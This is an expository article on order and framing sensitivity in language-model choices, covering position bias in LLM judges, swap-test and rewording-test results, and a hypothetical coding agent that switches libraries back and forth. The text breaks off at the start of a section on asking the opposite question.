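# Order and framing sensitivity as a source of reversals in language-model choices

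## What a reversal is and how a model comes to choose twice

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, now make many small choices on people's behalf. A model may pick the better of two essays or choose a software library for a new program. Order and framing sensitivity is a model's tendency to choose differently when the same options are reordered or reworded. It matters most when a model answers the same question again, because the second answer can reverse the first.

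Suppose a coding agent, a model that works through a programming task in many steps, needs a library to access a database, and either Drizzle or Prisma would work. The agent reads a list with Drizzle at the top, picks Drizzle and writes several files that depend on it. Two steps later it reopens the question, this time with Prisma at the top of the list, so it picks Prisma and rewrites the files. Then it reconsiders once more and goes back to Drizzle, having learned nothing about either library since its first choice.

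This episode is imaginary, but the choice is that close for at least one model. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 2,430 open requests such as "i need a database, what should i use". In their JavaScript web project, Claude Opus 4.5 picked Drizzle 60% of the time and Prisma 40%. Opus 4.6 picked Drizzle every time. In a later edition of the survey, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, the newer Claude Fable favoured Drizzle by 13 to 1.

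### How a model draws an answer

A prompt is the whole text that a model receives before it answers. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, processes a prompt. Software first converts the text into tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model takes these tokens and produces new ones, which software converts back into text. To produce each new token, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Two runs on an identical prompt can therefore produce different answers. This variation is called *sampling noise*.

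A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the draw. If a model gives two candidate tokens the probabilities p and q at temperature 1, then at temperature T the odds between them become (p/q)^(1/T). Suppose a model favors "Drizzle" over the alternative by 60% to 40%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares those odds to 2.25 to 1, so the model picks Drizzle about 69% of the time. Raising it to 2 reduces that to about 55%. As T approaches 0, the model always picks the more probable token, and "temperature 0" is shorthand for this, though hosted models can still vary a little at that setting. A model that writes out reasoning before it answers makes many draws along the way, so the arithmetic applies to each token but not to the final choice.

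Temperature 0 hides the noise in a model's choices without strengthening its preference. A model that favors an option 51 to 49 gives the same answer every time, just like one that favors it 99 to 1, but a shift of two percentage points is enough to reverse all of the first model's answers.

### Asking once and asking again

Much of the evidence on order comes from *judges*, language models that decide which of two answers is better. This is a *pairwise choice*, in which the prompt shows the model two options and it must pick one. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models a similar task. Each prompt contained a question and two long answers, and the model had to predict which answer a human would prefer, with "no preference" also allowed. A judge starts with neither answer and its task ends when it picks one, so it has no earlier choice to undo.

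An agent works differently, because a program keeps calling the model. In the loop Bolin describes, the program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to run a command. If it is a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. Codex makes every call self-contained, so the only information the model has about its earlier steps is what the new prompt contains.

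A model chooses twice whenever two of these prompts raise the same question. A prompt can raise it implicitly, for example through a line in the agent's plan or a search result that lists both libraries again. When the question comes up the second time, the agent has an *incumbent*, the option it currently holds, and a *challenger*, the one it is considering instead.

The second prompt always differs from the first. Usually it is just longer, because Codex tries to keep the old prompt unchanged at the start of the new one. But when a conversation grows past a set length, Codex replaces the history with a smaller substitute, a step called compaction, and some of the reasons for an earlier choice may be lost. The order of a prompt's contents can also change by accident. Bolin mentions an early bug that made Codex list tools from outside servers in an inconsistent order. He brings it up because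 it wasted computation and doesn't suggest that it altered any choice, but the Drizzle episode depends on this kind of reordering.

### What counts as a reversal

A *reversal* is a run of three choices between the same two options in which the chooser picks A, then B, then A again (or B, A, B), with no new information that would justify the changes. An agent that switches from Drizzle to Prisma and stays there has not reversed, even if it switched for a bad reason.

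A *position flip* occurs when a model picks a different option because the same two options appear in the opposite order. Experimenters can measure flips in a model that judges options but never acts on its answers, whereas a reversal requires a sequence of choices. A model could flip on half of all pairs and still never reverse, if it is shown its earlier choice and repeats it.

The definition of a reversal excludes switches that new information warrants. Suppose that the agent drops Drizzle because its tests fail, then discovers that the cause was a mistyped password, and goes back. The sequence is A, B, A, and every step was reasonable. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, discussed a similar problem for people. Because choices happen at different moments, one can always claim that each reflected a ranking that made sense at that moment, and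 then no series of choices could show that anyone was irrational. They thought it more plausible to treat a preference as a disposition that lasts over a period, with single choices as evidence for it. They would then reconsider a verdict of irrationality if they learned that the person had changed his mind during that period. The definition of a reversal is stricter, because a change of mind excuses a switch only if something has happened to warrant it.

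A reversal needs only two options, but it is easy to confuse with a *non-transitive preference*, a cycle over three options in which a chooser prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such a chooser may always give the same answer for each pair, and so never reverse, even though a series of trades can lead it back to the option it started with.

Psychologists and economists use "preference reversal" for a contradiction between choosing and pricing, rather than between two choices. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, trace it to experiments that Lichtenstein and Slovic published in 1971. People choose between two lotteries, one with a good chance of a modest prize and one with a small chance of a large prize, and separately name the price at which they would sell each. Often they choose the first lottery but put the higher price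 on the second. Collins and James found fewer contradictions when people answered in probabilities instead of dollars, and a model of partly random choice could account for those that remained. The second finding is relevant to language models too, since noise alone can look like a contradiction in preferences.

### What can differ between two askings

Two choices can differ in the random draw, in the presentation (the order of the options, the wording and the other options listed), and in the visible history, which is the record in the prompt of what the agent has already chosen and done. All of these changed at once in the Drizzle episode, so we can't conclude from that episode alone that the order of the list caused the reversal.

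In a small demonstration that opens their paper, Guan and colleagues told GPT-4o mini about a son who builds Lego castles from instructions and a daughter who designs Lego gardens, then asked which child was smarter. The model picked the son when "my son" was the first answer choice and the daughter when "my daughter" was first. They sent the two questions in parallel while logged out so that neither answer could influence the other, but the answers could still differ because of random sampling. A model with no preference for either child and no sensitivity to order would give two different answers half the time, and would pick the first-listed child both times in a quarter of such trials.

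Repeating an identical prompt isolates the effect of random sampling. Ong and Vikati ran each prompt three times per model and reset the project's files between prompts. All three runs produced the same tool 73% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time for database libraries. Neither the wording of the request nor a memory of earlier runs can explain the disagreements. Some may be measurement error, because Ong and Vikati had Claude Code read each response and extract the recommended tool. They also tried five phrasings per category and found that rewording the question produced a different top tool in about 24% of cases. In categories where identical prompts already led to different tools, some of these changes would have happened without rewording. The phrasings also weren't all strictly equivalent: "add user authentication" is an order, while another version invited the agent to recommend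 whatever worked best.

The amount of noise also depends on the model. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) looked at which Python libraries models import when they write code. It found that open-source models kept to the same core libraries from run to run, while closed-source models varied more. Noise measured in one model is therefore a poor baseline for another.

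To isolate the effect of presentation, an experimenter changes the order or wording and keeps everything else the same. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose between two tools for a single request at temperature 0, and ran every trial in both orders. In trials where the two descriptions were identical, so that only position differed, the models chose the first-listed tool far more often. (In a looser exploratory experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to choose the second.) *BiasBusters* (2025) had models choose among five interchangeable tools at temperature 0.5, and ran each query five times, rotating the list so that every tool appeared once in each position. This rotation evens out the effect of order when the aim is to study something else.

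History is hard to hold constant because an agent's record grows by design. A swap test in fresh conversations removes the history altogether, which makes the test clean but unlike the situation of an agent that can read in its own prompt which library it has installed. To measure the record's effect, an experimenter has to ask the second question both with and without the earlier choice in view.

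### Same options, same choice

A position flip violates *description invariance*, the principle that describing the same options differently should not change the choice. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman called this principle so basic that theorists tacitly assume it instead of stating it as an axiom to test. They considered two descriptions equivalent if the chooser, on reflection, would regard them as descriptions of the same problem.

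A 1982 study asked people to choose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Some read that of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 live through the post-operative period; others read that 10 die during surgery or in that period. Each group read figures for radiation worded in the same way as those for surgery. No patients die during radiation treatment, but fewer are alive after five years than with surgery. Radiation was preferred by 18% of those who read about survival and 44% of those who read about deaths. This is a *framing effect*, a change of choice caused by wording that leaves the facts and the options the same. Experienced physicians were no less prone to it than clinic patients. Each respondent saw only one version, so the experiment shows a difference between groups but not how many individuals would have changed their choice when the wording changed.

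Swapping two items in a list is a redescription in the same sense, as long as the order carries no information. A reader has some reason to favour the top result if a search engine puts the better-documented library first, but not if the results were randomly shuffled. Praise, too, may or may not carry information. Wang added phrases such as "A world-class weather forecast tool" to some descriptions, which makes no claim anyone could check. Another added phrase described a tool as popular among agent developers, which would be weak evidence in its favour if true, so a model that responds to it is not obviously breaking the principle.

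### What a return costs

The money pump is an old philosophical argument that a person whose preferences form a cycle is irrational. Davidson and colleagues, who credit the idea for their example to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, imagined a Mr. S. with three job offers: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant for the rank, but assistant to full for the money. A department head can therefore charge him a small fee to trade for a job he prefers, and repeat this indefinitely. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells the story with fees of $20, so that after three trades the victim holds his first contract again and is $60 poorer. Gustafsson accepts that foresight blocks this version, since a person who sees the whole series coming will take one trade and then stop. He constructs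 another in which the victim pays at the first step because he predicts that refusing would lead him, through his own later choices, to a job he likes less.

The money-pump argument concerns an agent with cyclic preferences over three options, which Gustafsson holds constant throughout. It needs some changes to apply to reversals. An agent whose choice depends on presentation could be pumped with two options by anyone who controls the order of the list and can charge for each switch. Its weakness would be in how it responds to descriptions, and it might have no cyclic preferences at all.

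The loss does not depend on an exploiter either. For Gustafsson, the payment need not be money; the chooser only has to end up with a worse version of something it could have kept for free. Let s₁ be the work of moving the project from Drizzle to Prisma and s₂ the work of moving it back. After a reversal, the agent has Drizzle again but has done s₁ + s₂ of work. This is a waste whichever library is better, because the agent could have had the same library without the two rewrites by staying put. If Drizzle is better, the first switch was a mistake; if Prisma is better, the second was; and if they are equally good, there was no reason for either. In a loop like Codex's, the record of both rewrites also lengthens every later prompt until compaction removes it.

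## Swap tests: how often the order of two options decides the choice

In a swap test, an experimenter asks a model to choose between the same two options, such as Drizzle and Prisma, in both orders, then compares the answers to see whether order alone changes the choice. Most published tests use models as judges, so they measure how much order influences a single choice, not how an agent behaves when it already holds one of the options.

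### Counting flips

The experimenter sends the model a prompt that lists option A before option B, then sends the same prompt in a new conversation with B listed first. Models acting as judges usually answer with a position label, such as "Assistant 1", so the experimenter has to translate each answer back into the option in that position. If a judge answers "Assistant 1" both times, it has picked A and then B, which is a position flip, whereas "Assistant 1" followed by "Assistant 2" means it picked A both times.

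Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, put this into a formula. Let c_AB be the option that the judge picks when A comes first, and c_BA the option it picks when B comes first. Over N pairs,

flip rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[c_AB ≠ c_BA]

where each term of the sum is 1 if the two choices differ and 0 if they match. A judge that always picks the first position has a flip rate of 1. A judge that tosses a coin has one of about 0.5, so a flip rate means little until we know how noisy the judge is.

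When swap tests allow ties, some experimenters count a judge as inconsistent if it picks A in one order and calls a tie in the other, even though it never picked B. Their inconsistency rates aren't directly comparable with those from tests that force a choice.

Researchers have used swap tests for as long as they have used language models as judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) applied the test to Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found strong position bias in all three, mostly towards the first answer. The judges always declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so a test with identical answers would have missed the bias. Those models are long obsolete, but *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports the same pattern in newer judges from Anthropic and DeepSeek. They called every identical pair a tie in both orders, yet order affected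 their verdicts when one answer displayed citations and the other didn't.

### Order or noise?

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, ran one of the largest swap tests, with 15 judges, 22 tasks and over 150,000 evaluations. The judges came from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. They compared answers by about 40 models with a fixed baseline answer to the same question, using two benchmarks, MTBench for general conversation and DevBench for software development. The study uses three measures:

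- *Repetition stability* is the share of the most common answer when a judge sees an identical prompt several times, averaged over prompts. A judge that answers A, A, B scores 0.67 on that prompt.
- *Position consistency* is the share of pairs on which the same option wins in both orders. In a forced choice it equals 1 minus the flip rate.
- *Preference fairness* gives the direction of the bias. It comes down to the number of pairs on which the judge picks the last position both times, minus the number on which it picks the first both times, rescaled to run from −1 (always first) to +1 (always last).

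On MTBench, position consistency ranged from 0.57 for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 0.82 for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so swapping the two options changed the outcome on 18% to 43% of pairs, depending on the model.

Repetition stability can be used to estimate how much of this inconsistency is noise. Shi and colleagues took a smaller sample of prompts and ran each one three times at temperature 1. With three runs, the chance that two disagree is at most 2 × (1 − stability). GPT-4 had a stability of 0.97, so two identical prompts would produce different verdicts at most 6% of the time, while swapping the order changed 18%. The evidence is even clearer for GPT-4o, whose stability rounded to 1.00 although the swap changed 24% of its verdicts. For Claude 3 Haiku, with a stability of 0.89, the swap changed 43% of verdicts, and noise could account for up to 22 of those 43 percentage points.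 Shi and colleagues conclude that the position bias of capable judges is not random variation. That is convincing for the GPT-4 models, but noise may explain a good part of the weaker judges' inconsistency.

Shaik and colleagues removed most of this uncertainty by running their judges with greedy decoding (temperature 0). Each judge wrote brief reasoning, a confidence score from 0 to 100, and then a one-token verdict. The main dataset was 534 answer pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark that supplies a reference verdict for each pair. On a subset of 100 pairs, chosen before the test, they also repeated the original order as a control.

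| Judge | Flip rate, JudgeBench (534 pairs) | Flip rate, MT-Bench (1,802 pairs) | Verdicts changed by repeating the order (of 100) | Verdicts changed by swapping the order (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 37.9% | 0 | 47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 17.2% | 0 | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 17.3% | 0 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 19.2% | 0 | 43 |

The control repeats each prompt in the same order, so only noise can change the verdict. After a swap, noise and order can both change it, so any increase in the flip rate is due to order. Qwen3-1.7B changed 50.4% of its verdicts after a swap and none when the order stayed the same, so its verdicts depended on position about half the time. The swap test alone could not have distinguished this from random choice, which would change about half of the verdicts in both cases.

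With no changes in 100 repeats, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is far below even the 19 changes for Qwen3-4B. The control shows that order caused the flips in this experiment. Because greedy decoding suppresses noise by design, the control doesn't show how much noise the same judges would add at the higher temperatures many applications use. The flip rates also cover only pairs for which all four judges gave a valid verdict in both orders, which was 86% of the JudgeBench pairs and 75% of the MT-Bench comparisons.

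Other studies report higher rates without this control. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. They allowed ties, counted a switch between a winner and a tie as inconsistent, and did not separate order effects from noise. They repeated the full evaluation ten times with two Qwen judges and got almost the same overall rate each time, but this doesn't rule out noise, because a judge that answered at random would also have a steady overall rate. They also varied the temperature, which is a more informative check. Inconsistency changed little, and it should have changed more if sampling were the main cause.

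Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how much a judge's verdicts vary when it repeats the same comparison. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each at temperature 1. Yagubyan also uses the term "flip rate", but for the share of trials that depart from the judge's own majority verdict. This rate averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the medians were only 4% and 6% because a few contested questions accounted for most of the flips. At temperature 0 the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small irregularities in how OpenAI's servers compute an answer. Order is another possible cause, because the experiment shuffled the two answers between trials. A judge whose verdict depended entirely on order would split its votes about evenly, and GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate did reach 50% on one question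 at temperature 0.

### Close pairs flip more often

Order matters most when the two answers are about equally good. Shi and colleagues measured the quality gap as the distance between one half and the win rate of the model that wrote the answer. To calculate the win rate, they gave the model one point for each pair it won in both orders and half a point for each tie or inconsistent pair, then divided by the number of pairs. Judges became more consistent as the gap grew, and this held for each judge and on both benchmarks. Prompt length had very little effect.

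Part of this relationship is built into the measure, though. An inconsistent pair counts as half a win, which pulls the win rate towards one half. If a judge flipped on every pair, the quality gap would be zero whatever the answers were like. More generally, position consistency can never fall below twice the gap. To avoid this, the study would need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the judge's flips.

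Feng and colleagues provide one. They collected 650 questions and generated two sets of six answers for each. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. A separate scoring model confirmed that the hard answers were closer in quality, and human researchers needed 10.4 minutes to compare a hard pair against 7.3 for an easy one. Every one of the 13 judges was less consistent on the hard set. Five of them show the range:

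| Judge | Inconsistent on easy pairs | Inconsistent on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |

Like the study's other figures, these include ties and noise, but the comparison is fair because both sets used the same procedure. The result also doesn't depend on Gemini's writing style. When a Qwen model wrote the hard answers instead, the rate for the judge Qwen3-4B fell only from 38.8% to 38.6%.

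Feng and colleagues also tested people, who were inconsistent on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. But they gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so these numbers mostly measure how often two people disagree, not how often one person would reverse their choice.

A simple model explains why close pairs are vulnerable. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, describe each verdict with two numbers. The first, θ, is how strongly the content favours A over B. The second, β, is the pull of the first position. The logarithm of the odds that the judge picks A over B is then

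- 2θ + 2β when A comes first, and
- 2θ − 2β when B comes first.

If β is positive, the first position helps A in one order and B in the other. The more probable choice changes with the order exactly when β is larger than θ in absolute value. A judge with a modest position bias will therefore give the same verdict in both orders when one answer is clearly better, and flip when the two are nearly equal. On this account, a flip may reflect little more than indifference.

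Flips coincide with less accurate verdicts. In the experiment by Shaik and colleagues, the judges' verdicts in the original order matched the reference on 60% to 69% of the pairs that didn't flip, but on only 47% to 51% of those that did. A result near 50% is unavoidable for the pairs that flipped, because a judge that picks a different answer in each order must be right once and wrong once.

### Which position judges favour

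The 2023 finding that most judges favour the first answer no longer holds as a general rule. Zhang and colleagues estimated β for three judges that compared news summaries at temperature 0, and all three estimates were negative, which means the judges favoured the second position. The estimate was close to zero for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (−0.11), but −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For two equally good summaries (θ = 0), and leaving ties aside, these values imply odds in favour of the second position of about 1.2 to 1 for DeepSeek, 3 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini and 110 to 1 for Claude Haiku. The raw counts show the same preference. Claude Haiku picked the second position in both orders on 794 pairs and the first position in both orders on one. For GPT-4o-mini the counts were 273 and 27, and for DeepSeek 68 and 38.

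The same judge can prefer different positions on different material. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost perfectly balanced on MTBench, with a preference fairness score of 0.01, but preferred the last position on DevBench, with a score of 0.22. GPT-4 went from 0.02 on MTBench to −0.13 on DevBench, where it preferred the first position. Claude 3 Haiku was the most extreme case. On DevBench, it picked the same winner in both orders only 23% of the time and preferred the last position, with a score of 0.75.

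Yagubyan reports the opposite direction from *BayesJudge* for GPT-4o-mini, which chose the first answer in most trials on 21 of 29 questions. This evidence is weak because the answers labelled A all came from GPT-4o-mini itself, so the judge may have favoured its own writing, as Yagubyan acknowledges. The order also varied between trials, so a majority for one answer over 50 trials may not reflect a preference for a position.

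Position can influence a judge even when it reads only one answer. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) asked six open-weight judges to score single texts using a rubric that lists what each score from 1 to 5 means. They rotated the list so that each score appeared equally often in each place. Without position bias, a judge would choose the score in each place 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the score listed last 31.4% of the time and the score listed first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first more often than the last (27.8% against 16.8%), while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Reordering the rubric changed which of several candidate answers scored highest for 15% to 41% of prompts.

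Xu and colleagues conclude that the direction of the bias comes from the model, since all six judges received the same prompts. Their data support this, but the shifts between MTBench and DevBench suggest that the task also matters. An engineer who measures a judge's bias on one kind of task can't assume that the same correction will work on another.

### Why position can matter to a transformer

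Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through *attention*. The network computes its internal representation of a token using the representations of other tokens. Two features of this design allow position to affect the output.

In *causal attention*, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. A judge model comparing two answers therefore processes the second with access to the first, but the first without access to the second. This gives the answers different roles even if they are equally good. The verdict comes after both and can draw on both, but the model built its representations of them under unequal conditions.

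The other feature is *position encoding*. Attention by itself doesn't encode how far apart two tokens are, so designers add information about each token's place in the text. The same sentence therefore produces somewhat different internal values at the start of a prompt than near its end, and those differences can affect the final verdict.

This explanation has some experimental support. Shi and colleagues say that recent methods that modify causal attention and position encoding inside the model are effective at eliminating position bias, though outsiders can't apply them to companies' closed models. But the design only makes a bias possible and doesn't determine its direction. Gemma-3-27B and GPT-OSS-20B are both transformers with causal attention, and they lean in opposite directions. Differences in training presumably account for much of that.

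### Predicting a flip from the inside

Shaik and colleagues also asked whether a judge's internal state could predict, before the options were swapped, whether its verdict would flip. They recorded the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that a transformer updates layer by layer for each token, just before the judge gave its verdict in the original order. They then trained a *linear probe*, a classifier that converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the verdict will flip. They used the swapped run only to determine which pairs had flipped, so the probe never saw the swapped prompt.

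The probe's AUROC measures how often it gives a flipping pair a higher probability than a non-flipping one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. On pairs unseen in training, the probe scored from 0.621 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.850 for Qwen3-8B. A baseline predictor used information available without the residual stream: the judge's stated confidence, the gap between its scores for the two verdicts, the difference in length between the answers, and which answer it had picked. The probe scored 0.062 to 0.113 higher than this baseline for each of the four judges. On MT-Bench, it scored 0.685 to 0.853 without retraining.

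If flips come from near-ties in the judge's evaluation of two answers, a narrow gap between its scores for the two verdicts should predict them. The gap alone predicted flips fairly well for Qwen3-8B (0.743) but was almost useless for Llama-3.1-8B (0.518), which suggests that not every flip comes from a near-tie visible in the model's output.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information related to flipping, but not that the model uses this information to reach its verdict or represents its own sensitivity to order. The probe could be detecting something correlated with flips, such as question difficulty. Shaik and colleagues say that their results are predictive, not causal. They also haven't tested whether the probe would save work in practice, for example by letting an experimenter swap only the pairs with a high predicted risk.

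### Larger and newer judges

Most of the detailed evidence comes from judges that are small, old or both. The four models that Shaik and colleagues tested have at most 8 billion parameters, and the judges that Shi and colleagues studied date from 2024 or earlier. There is less evidence on more recent models, and it is mostly based on other measures.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far each judge's share of verdicts for the first position departs from one half. This lean was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Larger models generally leaned less, but a small lean doesn't imply a low flip rate, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. A judge that picks the first position both times on 20% of pairs and the second position both times on another 20% has a flip rate of 40%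 and a lean of zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro may be an example. It had the smallest lean of the judges here, yet Feng and colleagues found its verdicts inconsistent on a quarter of hard pairs, although they used different material and their count includes ties.

Net lean also doesn't show how much a model's preference for one position depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a net lean of only 0.041 in *Reliability without Validity*, but in the news-summary experiment by Zhang and colleagues, almost all of its order-driven verdicts favored the second position.

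*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) directly compared the effects of order and noise. It had models sort texts into ranked categories and changed the order in which the prompt listed the categories. The reordering altered between 9.9% and 19.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers (95% confidence interval), while noise altered between 2.4% and 8.3%. For the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the intervals were 14.6% to 25.5% for order and 3.5% to 10.2% for noise. The task isn't a pairwise choice, but the results show that order still has an effect beyond noise in a leading model from 2026.

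*WARP* (2026), a paper on modelling public opinion, swapped the order of the answers shown to five judges and recorded a tie whenever a judge's verdicts were inconsistent. The share of ties was 46% for Claude Sonnet 4, 48% to 61% for Mistral Large 3 and 63% to 71% for DeepSeek v3.2. The paper treats a higher share as a sign of stronger position bias, but genuine ties would also raise it, so these figures are at best upper limits on the flip rate.

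At the other extreme, *Maya a1* (2026) rotated the options in three classification tasks for Gemma 4 31B, and the answer changed on 0.0% to 2.4% of items. The model was right more than 96% of the time, so usually one option was clearly correct and order could have little effect. For GPT-5.5, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* found that the win rate of answers with citations differed by 2.7 percentage points between the two orders. This too is a net figure, so the share of individual choices that flipped could be higher.

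None of these studies includes the flagship models that the leading companies have released since mid-2026. They also don't test the kind of choice in the Drizzle episode, where the model picks a tool for its own use and both options would work. The results for close pairs are probably a better guide to that kind of choice than the near-zero rates on questions with one right answer.

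## Rewording tests: wording, question form and added options

A swap test changes only the order of the options. A rewording test keeps the options in place and describes them differently, asks a different question about them, or adds another option. Rewording tests are harder to interpret because a new description, unlike a new order, may change the information the model is given, and the model could then be responding sensibly if it changes its answer. Noise and position bias can also cause changes that look like effects of wording.

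### The same facts in different words

Suppose an agent that uses Drizzle reads one of these two lines in a test report:

- "94 of 100 tests pass with Drizzle."
- "6 of 100 tests fail with Drizzle."

Each line implies the other, as long as every test either passes or fails. An agent that would keep Drizzle after reading the first line but switch to Prisma after reading the second shows a framing effect.

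Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tested looser rewordings on a large scale. Their benchmark, FRAGILE, contains 24,070 two-way choices from four domains: moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles, such as a duty at work and a duty to family. A model first answers the original version. It then answers a rewritten version that favours the option it did not pick. There are three types of rewriting:

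- *Value-tinted narration* retells the scenario so that it stresses a value on the other option's side, such as security or care for others, without naming the value.
- *Temporal slice* places the consequences of the model's original choice in the distant future and those of the other option in the coming days.
- *Narrative vividness* leaves the original choice as it was and turns the other option into an action scene. "Censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

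Each model answered every version ten times at temperature 0.7, and the majority answer counted as its choice. For comparison, the models also answered neutral paraphrases, which changed the wording without favouring either option. The table gives the share of choices that changed after each type of rewriting, with the share for neutral paraphrases in brackets.

| Rewriting | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
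|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Temporal slice | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Narrative vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

Hwang and colleagues report that 28.6% of choices changed on average, but paraphrases alone changed 11% to 23%. Compared with paraphrases, value-tinted narration changed another 15 to 26 percentage points, temporal-slice rewriting another 7 to 18, and vividness no more. The results also varied widely by domain. Temporal-slice rewriting changed 78.8% of Llama's triage choices but only 11.5% of its choices in moral dilemmas, where paraphrases changed 15.5%. These models are small, but Hwang and colleagues report similar patterns in larger and closed-source ones.

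The design accounts for order by including a second copy of each scenario with the options swapped. The paraphrase figures, however, combine noise with the effect of neutral rewording, because two batches of ten answers to the same prompt can have different majorities when a model is nearly undecided.

The bigger doubt is whether the rewritten versions preserve the facts. A language model scored each one for this, and the averages were between 4.4 and 4.9 out of 5, but its instructions were to treat shifts in timing as framing, not as factual changes. One rewrite that received full marks changed a plan to fund a community's "immediate needs" into one to fund its "enduring needs", which is arguably a different plan. Another described sacrificing a child to stop a disaster as "the one action that will prevent it", although the original had not ruled out alternatives. The vivid rewrites seem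 to stay closest to the facts, and they changed no more choices than paraphrases did. FRAGILE is therefore good evidence that a slanted retelling can change a model's choice, but weaker evidence that wording does so when the facts are strictly the same.

*FRAGILE* (2026), a conference version, adds in its abstract that the changes consistently followed the direction of the frame. But every rewrite favours the option the model didn't pick the first time, and when there are only two options, any change has to go to that one. The increase over the paraphrase rate is therefore better evidence of a directional effect.

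Hwang and colleagues also instructed the models to evaluate the options objectively. The share of changed choices rose to between 51% and 53%, about what coin tosses would produce. They found that such instructions often shift the answers to the original scenario too, so the rise may not mean the models became more sensitive to framing.

### Fifty ways of asking for a preference

It is also possible to leave the options alone and reword only the question. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, started with "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and had a language model paraphrase it until they had 50 versions. They put these questions to five models about pairs of first names, invented city names and numbers below 1,000. As with Drizzle and Prisma, neither option was wrong. (The title refers to the models'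 mild preference for names with soft sounds, like "bouba", over sharp ones, like "kiki".)

For each kind of material, each model was given 200 pairs in both orders with all 50 questions, for a total of 20,000 choices at temperature 1. Blumer and colleagues then used a statistical model to divide the variation in the outcomes among three sources. Depending on the language model and the material, the wording of the question accounted for 1% to 20% of the variation and the particular pair for 3% to 42%. They attribute the remaining 51% to 92% to noise.

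That remainder probably also includes some effects of wording. Each combination of pair, order and question ran only once, so the analysis can't distinguish a random draw from a question that favours the first name in one pair and the second name in another. The 50 questions still differed by more than noise would explain in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and material, and both exceptions involved Gemini 3 Flash.

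Some of the questions were not equivalent. When asked which of two names or cities it would "put first", a model almost always picked the one that came first in the alphabet, and with numbers it picked the smaller one. It had apparently taken the question as a request to sort. Another version asked which option had "greater intrinsic value", which for two numbers could easily mean the larger one.

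Sorting also made the answers look very consistent. In a separate analysis of an older dataset, Blumer and colleagues looked for the ranking that agreed with as many of the choices as possible, then counted the choices that contradicted it. When the model was asked which number to put first, only 0.2% of its choices contradicted the ranking, compared with a third when it was asked which number it would "personally fancy". A low rate of contradictions therefore doesn't show that a model has a strong preference, because the model may just be following a simple rule that the wording suggested.

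Running both orders balanced out position bias overall, but wording also affected the bias. Commands such as "Please identify your preferred option" seemed to increase the bias toward the first position.

### Asking the opposite question

An experimenter can also ask about the same comparison from the other side:

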